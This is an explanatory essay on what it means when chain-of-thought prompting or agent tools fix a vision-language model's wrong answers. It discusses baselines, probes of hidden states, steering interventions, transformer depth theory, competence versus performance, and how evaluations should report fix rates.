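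The rugby question shows how a closer look can help. In a single call, Claude Opus 5 received at most two frames per second, at reduced size. It saw a kneeling player in white, took this as a sign of defeat and named the wrong team. As an agent, it sampled the seconds after the final whistle at up to eight frames per second, enlarged the players and saw that the ones in white were celebrating. The model had better evidence the second time, so its corrected answer doesn't show that it had missed something in the original frames.

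The number of frames affects accuracy even without an agent. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8% on the video questions with at most 10 frames per video and 51.7% with up to 500. If a study compared a quick look at 10 frames with a careful look at 500, it would report a fix rate of at least 27% that had nothing to do with reasoning.

Agents repaired some kinds of error more often than others. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a cause to each failure based on the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. The agents repaired 34% of the failures in which a model had missed a decisive clue, and 39% or 40% of those in which it had misjudged a size or the direction something faced. They repaired only 24% of the failures in which a model had assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were aligned in depth. New errors of this kind almost equalled the repairs, so the total only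 fell from 102 to 101. The 102 cases include some pictures several times because four models answered the same questions, so the gap between 24% and the other rates is less certain than it looks.

One question of this kind was where a light bulb would land, relative to a man in the picture, if it fell. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered in all three single calls that the bulb would land behind him. As an agent, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a vertical line down the image and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It considered that the bulb might hang further back, but rejected this because it misread the light on his face.

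Guo and colleagues explain that zooming into a flat image can't recover depth. That can't be the whole explanation, because people saw the same flat images and answered about 95% of the physical and spatial questions correctly. In the bulb picture, the man had a shine on the top of his head and no shadow under his chin, which showed where the bulb was. The model had answered correctly three times before, either by using this evidence or by guessing, but the tools then gave it a precise measurement of the wrong thing.

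## Was the answer in the model before it reasoned?

When a model corrects its answer by reasoning step by step, the right answer may have come about in one of three ways:

- An unused answer. The model's internal state already settles the question, but the direct answer goes against it. In one set of computer-drawn scenes, a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state which of two objects was closer to the camera, while the model often named the other one because it was lower in the picture.
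- Separate ingredients. The model has the facts it needs but must still combine them. To answer a question about the person in a photograph, for example, it has to recognise the person and then recall the fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, call this a two-hop problem.
- A new computation. The written steps work out something that the model could not have worked out in a direct answer. Imagine a picture of five coloured cups above a long row of arrows, each of which swaps two of the cups. A model can find the final order by writing down the new order after every swap.

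Only an unused answer was in the model before it reasoned, but step-by-step prompting can fix a failure in all three ways.

### How written steps get around a fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. In a single pass, each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out in sequence. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. The vision encoder has its own layers, and their number is fixed too.

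Writing out the reasoning gets around this limit, because the next pass can use each written token starting at its first layer. After 100 tokens, a result may have gone through the whole network 100 times in a row.

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input grows can reproduce a single pass of a transformer. They then worked out what written steps add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that with T written steps, a transformer that calculates with a fixed number of bits can compute anything that a circuit of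 T gates can.

The number of steps matters, as these results show for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what constant-depth circuits can |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Some sequential problems, including the cups |
| A polynomial in n | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the last row is exact, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes: polynomially many steps allow those problems and no others.

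Finding the final order of the cups means composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. The constant-depth circuits that correspond to one pass of Li and colleagues' transformer can't do this for sequences of every length. A model can handle any number of swaps if it writes the order after each one, because each step needs only the previous order and the next arrow.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. Without written steps, the models could learn modular addition, which a computer can do in parallel. On the other three, including composing permutations, models that wrote out steps needed only a few layers, while those without written steps needed many layers or failed.

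### What the theorems leave open

The theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that the model calculates with limited precision. If precision can grow slowly with the input, the claim that a single pass can't compose permutations also depends on a widely believed conjecture. The positive results show only that some transformer could solve these problems with written steps. Training may not produce that transformer, and a real model may misread the arrows or write the wrong steps.

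The theorems also do not settle whether a particular model could have answered a particular question directly. A single question has a fixed size, so a network can answer it in one pass if it has enough layers or has memorised the answer. A few dozen layers may well be enough to track three swaps of five cups. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers without written steps could track short sequences and failed only when the sequences became too long for their number of layers. Models with more layers could track longer sequences.

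He and colleagues also point out that a task can be provably impossible for a single pass and still be easy in practice, because the proof may guarantee failure only on some very rare inputs. They therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it. If a transformer has accuracy s with its chain of thought and the ceiling is C, then replacing the chain with filler must lower its accuracy by at least s − C, however it was trained. When C is close to 100%, the bound no longer guarantees a meaningful drop.

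When the researchers erased open models' written reasoning on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The models clearly relied on that reasoning, but the result doesn't show that they could never have found the answers in a single pass. The most they could have solved that way is unknown.

The same uncertainty applies to the geometry problem about the four angles. A sum of four fractions has a fixed size, so the theorems don't rule out a correct direct answer.

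### Reading answers from hidden states

For every token, each layer of a model produces a vector called a hidden state. Researchers look for unused answers by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can identify which of two objects is closer to the camera. Closer objects tend to be lower in a photograph, so they created scenes where the closer object was higher. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on only 42.8% of these scenes.

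The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each object and subtracted one average from the other. They trained a probe on this difference, using other scenes, in which neither height nor apparent size indicated the answer. The probe was right on 99.0% of the scenes where height was misleading. Therefore, for at least 98% of the questions the model got wrong, its hidden states contained enough information for the probe to find the right answer. With a grey image, the probe's accuracy on these scenes fell to 63%, so it depended heavily on the picture.

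This is one of the clearest examples of an unused answer, yet step-by-step prompting did not get the model to use it. Accuracy with reasoning was 41.4%, so the prompt broke more answers than it fixed. The same thing happened with the drawn shapes, where a classifier could read which shape was in front even though the model had written the opposite.

In other failures, the model seems to have held the separate pieces of the answer rather than the answer itself. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, marked a shape or a point in one image and asked models which of four candidates in a second image matched it. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's results. The probe in the third column uses only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The readout in the last column directly compares the hidden states at the marked places.

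| Task | Model's answers | Probe at the answer | Readout at the marked places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Matching parts of different objects, such as the same leg on two animals | 44% | 43% | About 60% |

With the squiggles, the result of the comparison reached the place where the model forms its answer, but the model did not fully use it. A 21-point gap remained after correcting for a preference among the four answer letters. With the animals, the visual tokens held useful information, but the model had not combined it, so the probe could not find a better answer.

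Qwen's results on familiar shapes with names suggest how writing might help. The model could usually name the marked shape, and it always found the right letter when given a shape's name. Doing these two steps in sequence would give the right answer about 82% of the time, but the model scored only 63% on the question that combined them. Zhang did not test whether asking it to write the name first would close the gap.

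### Comparing a model with its own vision encoder

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gaps in *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*, which compared multimodal models with the vision encoders inside them. One task was to match a point between two photographs of the same scene, taken from different angles or in different light. The encoder DINOv2 matched 81.9% of the points correctly, while a model built on it scored 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Averaged over four encoders, the gap was 45.5 percentage points on this task and 21.7 on judging depth.

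Fu and colleagues could still read most of the information from the hidden states after the projector and in the layers of the language model. The models often gave much the same pattern of answers without the picture. Learned additions to the prompt helped only slightly. When Fu and colleagues trained one component at a time, training the language model gave the largest gain in accuracy on most tasks. By contrast, only training the encoder helped with the hidden words and fused characters that Gao and colleagues tested.

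These gaps don't mean that the models had already worked out the answers. To test an encoder's matching ability, Fu and colleagues compared its vectors at the reference point and the four candidates, then chose the candidate most similar to the reference. The model had to find and compare the points itself. This help can matter a lot. In Zhang's squiggle test, comparing the marked places gave nearly perfect scores even at the encoder's output, before the model had compared the images. For depth, Fu and colleagues trained an additional network to turn the encoder's vectors into distances. Their main models also used an old language model, Vicuna v1.5, although they found similar gaps in several more widely used models of the time.

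### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can detect information in a hidden state that later layers may not use. Zhang tested this by editing the part of Qwen's hidden state that the squiggle probe relied on. Removing that part, or making it two to four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The probe could read the matching result, but the model's answer did not depend on it, at least at that layer.

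Sometimes the information appears too late for the model to use, or doesn't last through the later layers. The title of *Too Late to Recall* refers to a timing problem. A model has to recognise what a picture shows before it can recall facts about it, which leaves fewer layers for the recall. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), the error of a linear probe for depth in Qwen3-VL rose about twelvefold between the first layer and the last, though the language model might still have held the depth information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

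Zou and Marttinen's scenes also contained a misleading cue, the height of objects in the picture. The model had learned from photographs in which lower objects are usually closer, and height seems to have influenced its answers more than depth order did.

A probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Researchers train it on correct answers, so it can learn a step from the picture to the answer that the model never computes. In *CueClash* (2026), probes on two Qwen3-VL models recovered the layout of a scene about as well as a separate predictor that received only two-dimensional measurements of the picture. The models' own answers and maps were much worse. The hidden states evidently contained enough information to compute the layout, but the probes may have been the first to compute it.

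A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions that its weak probe results may not mean the information is absent. Its probes received averages over the image, which can erase details that a finer method would find.

### What an intervention can add

To find out whether a model can use information in its hidden states, researchers change those states and see whether the answer changes. Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal in three steps:

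1. The probe's direction gives a number z, whose sign indicates which object is closer.
2. The researchers add a vector along that direction to the hidden states of the object it identifies as closer and subtract the same vector from the other object's.
3. The remaining layers process the edited states and produce an answer.

The edit raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the scenes with misleading heights from 42.8% to 71.4%, so it fixed at least half of the wrong answers. Edits in random directions made almost no difference, and reversing the edit pushed the answers the other way. The edit used only the model's own depth reading, not the correct answer for the scene.

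This is good evidence that a stronger depth signal could have produced the right answer. But the edit did more than uncover an existing process, because the added vector was about as long as an average hidden state at that layer, and the researchers had learned its direction from labelled scenes. The edit also worked much less well in some other models. Gemma-4-12B rose only from 34.0% to 37.6% on the same kind of scene, although a probe could read the depth order 99% of the time. On real photographs with misleading heights, Qwen gained 5.6 points and Gemma-4-31B lost 5.6.

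Some interventions openly supply information. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* describes an experiment that inserts depth features from a separate vision encoder into the language model. If accuracy rises, the language model can use depth in that form, but it may not have had that information before. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, add less outside information. They use the model's own attention to find the relevant parts of the image and hide the rest. Accuracy improved in several model families, which suggests that the models had located useful evidence without relying on it enough, although hiding the rest of the image also makes the question easier.

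Training can add an ability as well as reveal one. Zhang trained a small set of attention heads, the components that control which tokens draw on which others. These heads compare the two images and contain about 0.02% of the model's parameters. After training on 2,000 labelled examples, Qwen's accuracy on matching parts of different objects rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing these particular heads. The self-distillation that taught models to write out their steps when given images of text may also have added an ability rather than revealed one.

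### Moving the reasoning into the direct prompt

Two studies of text models transfer hidden states from a chain of thought into a direct answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B solve GSM8K word problems step by step. They then reran the direct prompt and replaced its last hidden state with one from the reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong with reasoning, at least one such replacement, or patch, led to the right answer.

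That figure counts a problem as recovered if any patch works, and a typical problem had thousands of them. The average success rate was 18% to 33%, depending on the layer, well above the direct prompt's 8.7% accuracy. For about a fifth of the successful patches, a random vector of the same length also worked. Patches often made the model start writing out its reasoning. When it wrote a full solution, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Much of the effect therefore came from getting the model to reason, as a step-by-step prompt does.

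Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 text tasks. For each question, they tried the hidden states from the model's reasoning one by one and sorted them by whether the patched model then gave the correct answer. If c⁺ is the average of the states that worked and c⁻ the average of those that failed, the direction for that question is:

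d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along d and let the model answer:

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

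The third row shows that the method recovered correct answers to 64% of the questions LLaMA had failed with both ordinary prompts, and 70% of those Qwen had failed. This looks like strong evidence of hidden answers, particularly because the models wrote only 19 tokens on average.

However, the states in c⁺ were selected using the answer key. On a yes/no question whose answer is yes, those are the states that make the model answer yes, so their average may just push it towards that word. This concern is serious because on Causal Judgement, a set of yes/no questions, a probe could barely distinguish Qwen's successful states from its failed ones across questions (it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance), yet the directions raised accuracy to 86%. The fourth row also suggests that the method can steer a model towards wrong answers about as effectively as towards right ones.

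The states also come from the reasoning, so they may contain results that the model reached only by writing. On arithmetic, the edited model still wrote out steps. LLaMA used 39 tokens on GSM8K problems, where a direct answer takes about one. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a system to predict d from the direct prompt, without the reasoning or the answer key, accuracy did not improve. The experiment shows that a state leading to the right answer usually exists, but not that the model could have reached it before reasoning.

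### Right answers among the alternatives

A model's usual answer is only one of the replies it could give. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, examined other replies without editing any hidden states. They had text models start with their second, third or a later choice of first token and then continue normally. One question asked how many apples a person and their father have in total if the person has three and the father has two more than that. The usual reply was five, which is wrong. In some of the alternatives, the model calculated that the father has five and then added three to get eight.

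The models could evidently reason without being told to. But the successful replies contained the reasoning, so they don't show that the models could have answered "eight" directly. Looking through ten replies also gives a model ten chances to be right. Wang and Zhou partly dealt with this by choosing the reply in which the model was most confident of its final answer, which requires no answer key.

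Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge of facts, which take little reasoning to recall. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, using scores from either the model's output probabilities or a probe on its hidden states. By this measure, three open text models encoded more knowledge internally than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

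This is closer than the apple problem to a case of the model having an answer it didn't use, because no written reasoning supplied the fact. But the probe scored answers that the researchers had given the model, and recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Reasoning could help with such a question only if it led the model to write down the right candidate.

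## What does a fix rate show about capability?

A fix rate describes a set of answers, while a claim about capability also covers what a model could do under other conditions. Two hypothetical models show how hard it is to infer capability from a fix rate. Each model looks at 1,000 pictures of red and blue counters and must say how many more red counters there are than blue.

| | Model A | Model B |
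|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the direct prompt | 600 | 600 |
| Failures that step-by-step prompting fixes | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Failures that a repeat of the direct prompt fixes | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Right answers that step-by-step prompting breaks | 60 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Failures where the model gives both counts correctly if asked for each in a one-number reply | 300 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
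| What its app does by default | Answers at once | Writes out the steps |

Both models have a fix rate of 40% and a baseline fix rate of 10%, and both improve from 60% to 70% accuracy. But model A can often give the two counts without written reasoning, while model B has to list the counters one by one.

### A competence that the test hid

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines too. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. The babies knew something about gravity, but their poor motor control had hidden it.

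Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend this argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They consider it a bias to assume that a failed test always means a lack of competence, because something else, such as a limit on computation, may have caused the failure. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper, and a model may likewise need to write out its steps. They take the large gains from step-by-step prompting as a sign that direct answers can hide abilities.

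One model can process its internal state repeatedly before it writes anything. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more, so extra computation changed its answer without any written steps.

By this definition, models A and B are both competent at the counter task, at least on many of the questions they failed. That seems right for model B if any method of finding the answer is acceptable, but it doesn't show that model B had the answer, or even the two counts, before it started writing. The puppet show removed the need for motor control but gave the babies no way to work out what gravity does. A step-by-step prompt removes the need to answer at once, and it also lets the model work out the answer as it writes.

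Whether the need to write is a mere obstacle therefore depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf discount a demand if it is conceptually independent of that ability. For example, a model may know English grammar and still do badly when asked which of two sentences is better. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to them avoids the problem. Similarly, writing is incidental to finding the difference between two groups of counters. But if the test is meant to measure telling the difference at a glance, the direct test was the right one and model B's 400 failures still count as failures.

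The same point affects comparisons with people. Firestone suggests giving people machine-like limits, such as seeing a picture only briefly, so a model's direct answers should not be compared with those of people who had time to study the image. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of whether researchers excuse people's slips as irrelevant to their competence but count the same slips against a model.

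### A different capability for each prompt?

Another option is to drop the idea of hidden abilities and treat each prompt as measuring a separate capability. Models A and B would then each have two capabilities, one at 60% and one at 70%, and the fix rate would only measure how much the two sets of correct answers overlap.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, might seem to support this, because they treat the prompt as one of the "background conditions" of a test. In fact they reject it. They hold that a new prompt changes the method of drawing out an ability but leaves the ability itself unchanged. Their definition is roughly this:

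A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever it tries.

Here, a model is "trying" to do X when its output is best explained as being directed at X, whether or not it has intentions. Researchers can test this by changing the input. If a model is trying to compare the counters, its answer should change when someone adds a red one and stay the same when someone changes the colour of the table. Suppose instead that a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

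According to Harding and Sharadin, step-by-step prompting doesn't affect whether a model tries, only how likely it is to succeed when it tries. That may not hold for every visual failure. By this test, the open models that tended to guess the same number of sides for every polygon weren't trying to count, so a prompt that got them to count would have changed whether they tried.

Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires only that suitable conditions exist, so they recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. Models A and B look less alike under that comparison. A prompt that asks for the two counts separately, and then for the difference, could fix up to 300 of model A's failures (75%) but would do little for model B.

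Other definitions give the prompt a larger role without defining a separate capability for each prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of questions and prompts. For a model to have a capability, this average must be well above a baseline and remain so when the wording changes slightly. If half the prompts were direct and half were step-by-step, both models would score 65%. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test conditions, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

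If every prompt measured a separate capability, no result would help to predict the next one. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours an account in which a capability gets its meaning from its links to other capabilities and to test results. Model A's correct counts are valuable because they suggest that it would also do well if asked for the total number of counters, perhaps without step-by-step prompting. Model B's fixes suggest success only where it has room to list the counters.

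### What users get by default

Someone choosing between the two apps will care most about the answers they give without special instructions. Model A's app is right 60% of the time and model B's 70%, although model A has the better claim to a hidden ability. If a share s of model A's users ask it to reason, their average accuracy is:

(1 − s) × 60% + s × 70%

If one user in twenty does so, the average is 60.5%.

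Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities, which depend on what users can change. If model A's app accepts free text, users can get 70% accuracy by asking for written steps, even if few of them do. They can't do this if the app offers only a fixed menu of questions.

Reasoning before answering is also a habit, or propensity, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that researchers should measure propensities as well as capabilities. More of a capability always improves results, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Model A gets some questions about counters wrong because it reasons too little, but too much reasoning can turn right answers about spatial relations into wrong ones. A default level of reasoning that suits most of an app's users can therefore still cause failures on one kind of question.

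### Why success and failure count differently

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can have an ability even if it shows it under only one suitable set of conditions. Reliable success with one prompt can therefore establish the ability, but failure with one prompt cannot rule it out. If step-by-step prompting fixes far more answers than the baseline, the model can do more of the task with that prompt. If it fixes none, a different prompt might still work. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that such abilities have sometimes been found long after a model's release.

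This argument applies more to groups of questions than to single ones. Repetition alone should fix about 40 of model A's failures, but a researcher can't tell which of the 160 fixes would have happened anyway, and so can't attribute any particular fix to chain-of-thought reasoning.

A model can also succeed at a task without having the capability the task is meant to test. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems, so a high score on that set may not show causal reasoning. A model can also succeed by luck. If it has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of success exceeds a set threshold.

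If a model fails the same question 100 times in a row under one prompt, its chance of success under that prompt is probably below 3%. To draw a wider conclusion about its capability, researchers have to change the conditions and remove the likely obstacles. Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

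Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether the shapes were the same. The researchers had ruled out poor image resolution as the cause, and the networks had the same two answer options as people. Firestone concludes that the difference from human vision was probably deep, at least for networks of that type.

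METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss its failures as spurious. Model A's 160 fixes do not show that its other 240 failures were also shallow.

### How much help is too much?

Any model can succeed if the prompt contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude such prompts because the model is only repeating what it was told. Their test also detects less obvious help, such as a prompt that says there are nine red counters and four blue ones when the question is how many more are red. If the model still answers five when researchers swap in a picture with different numbers, it is relying on the prompt rather than the picture.

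*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's success on a task under three conditions:

- "Natural capability" is its success with no help.
- "Intrinsic capability" is its success when it receives correct answers to the preliminary steps.
- "Resilience capability" is its success when those answers are wrong.

If the prompt gave the correct counts, models A and B would probably both subtract well. That would show that subtraction wasn't the main problem, but not that either model could count. If the prompt gave wrong counts, the answers would show how much each model relies on the prompt rather than the picture.

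A practical way to sort prompts is by whether someone had to look at the picture to write them. "Count each colour, then subtract" works for every picture in the set, and the model still has to get the numbers from the image. "Don't miss the red counter behind the cup" has to come from someone who has already found the counter, so part of the credit for the answer belongs to that person. When researchers build complex software around a model, the credit belongs to the whole system, which Harding and Sharadin would treat as a new model.

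Searching for a good prompt can also inflate the fix rate. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on the same 400 failures, and each prompt has a 10% chance of fixing any one of them. By luck alone, the best prompt will fix about 13%. If the researchers count a failure as fixed when any of the 20 prompts works, the fix rate will be about 88%. They need to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its fix rate on another.

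### What evaluators and laboratories do

Organisations that test for dangerous abilities usually want to know the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and software that lets a model work in repeated steps. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The protocol's checklist includes using a suitable baseline, running a pilot study, trying every prompting technique that might help (including chain of thought), and reporting negative as well as positive results.

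*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also favours best-case tests. It recommends letting people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. Best-case testing is a sensible way to find out whether anyone could get a model to do something dangerous, but it combines many kinds of help, which makes it hard to tell why an answer improved.

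Companies' commitments can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to use prompts, further training and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers scored the company 50% on this point because it had not shown that its methods would match the efforts of people trying to misuse the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires each test's elicitation methods to be listed in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

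Academic papers often leave out even the reasoning setting. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among those on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on. They argue that a capability claim without these details is a claim about a test configuration. They used an AI model to extract the data. About half of the full texts they could obtain were medical, so the figures may not apply to visual benchmarks.

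Some recent visual benchmarks, including those of Guo and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, report the setting, but overall accuracy at each setting is not enough to calculate a fix rate.

### What a study should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its core items are the exact model version, the capability being claimed and whether the model used reasoning, which they estimate would take about two sentences. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance as well as reporting them. A study of fix rates needs a few more details:

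1. The model version, the reasoning setting under each prompt and any tools.
2. Both prompts in full, how the researchers chose them, and any wording written for a particular picture.
3. The number of answers that were right both times, fixed, broken and wrong both times, on questions drawn regardless of the model's results.
4. The baseline fix rate from repeated direct runs, with the same number of attempts.
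5. Any separate evidence that the failures were shallow, such as correct descriptions.
6. Whether the claim is about the model under its best prompt or about a product with its default settings.

For model A, the report would give the counts in the table above and claim that the model answers more of these questions correctly when it writes out the steps. It could add that the model can often give both counts without writing out the steps. It should also state that users of the app can expect 60% accuracy on questions like these, because the app doesn't ask for written steps.

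The table below gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence permits, assuming correct labels and enough questions:

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under both prompts | The prompt changed accuracy by this amount, and the fix rate lies within a certain range |
| One corrected answer | The model can produce this answer at least once under this prompt |
| A fix rate without a baseline | This share of the wrong answers became right on a second attempt |
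| A fix rate clearly above repeat-run and rewording baselines | The prompt helps the model answer some questions that it otherwise tends to get wrong |
| The same, and filler text of equal length does not help | The content of the written steps matters |
| Correct descriptions of the details in the failed questions | The model can get those details from the image when asked for them |
| A classifier that reads the answer from hidden states before any reasoning | The hidden states contain enough information to work out the answer |
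| The same, and strengthening that signal corrects the model's answers | The model can use the information when the signal is stronger |
| Success after a hint about a particular picture | The model can finish the task from that point |
| Success with a product's default settings | Users can expect similar accuracy on similar questions |
| Repeated failure under one prompt | The model rarely or never succeeds under that prompt |
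| Failure under many prompts, after researchers have removed the likely obstacles | The model probably lacks the ability, though an untried method might still work |
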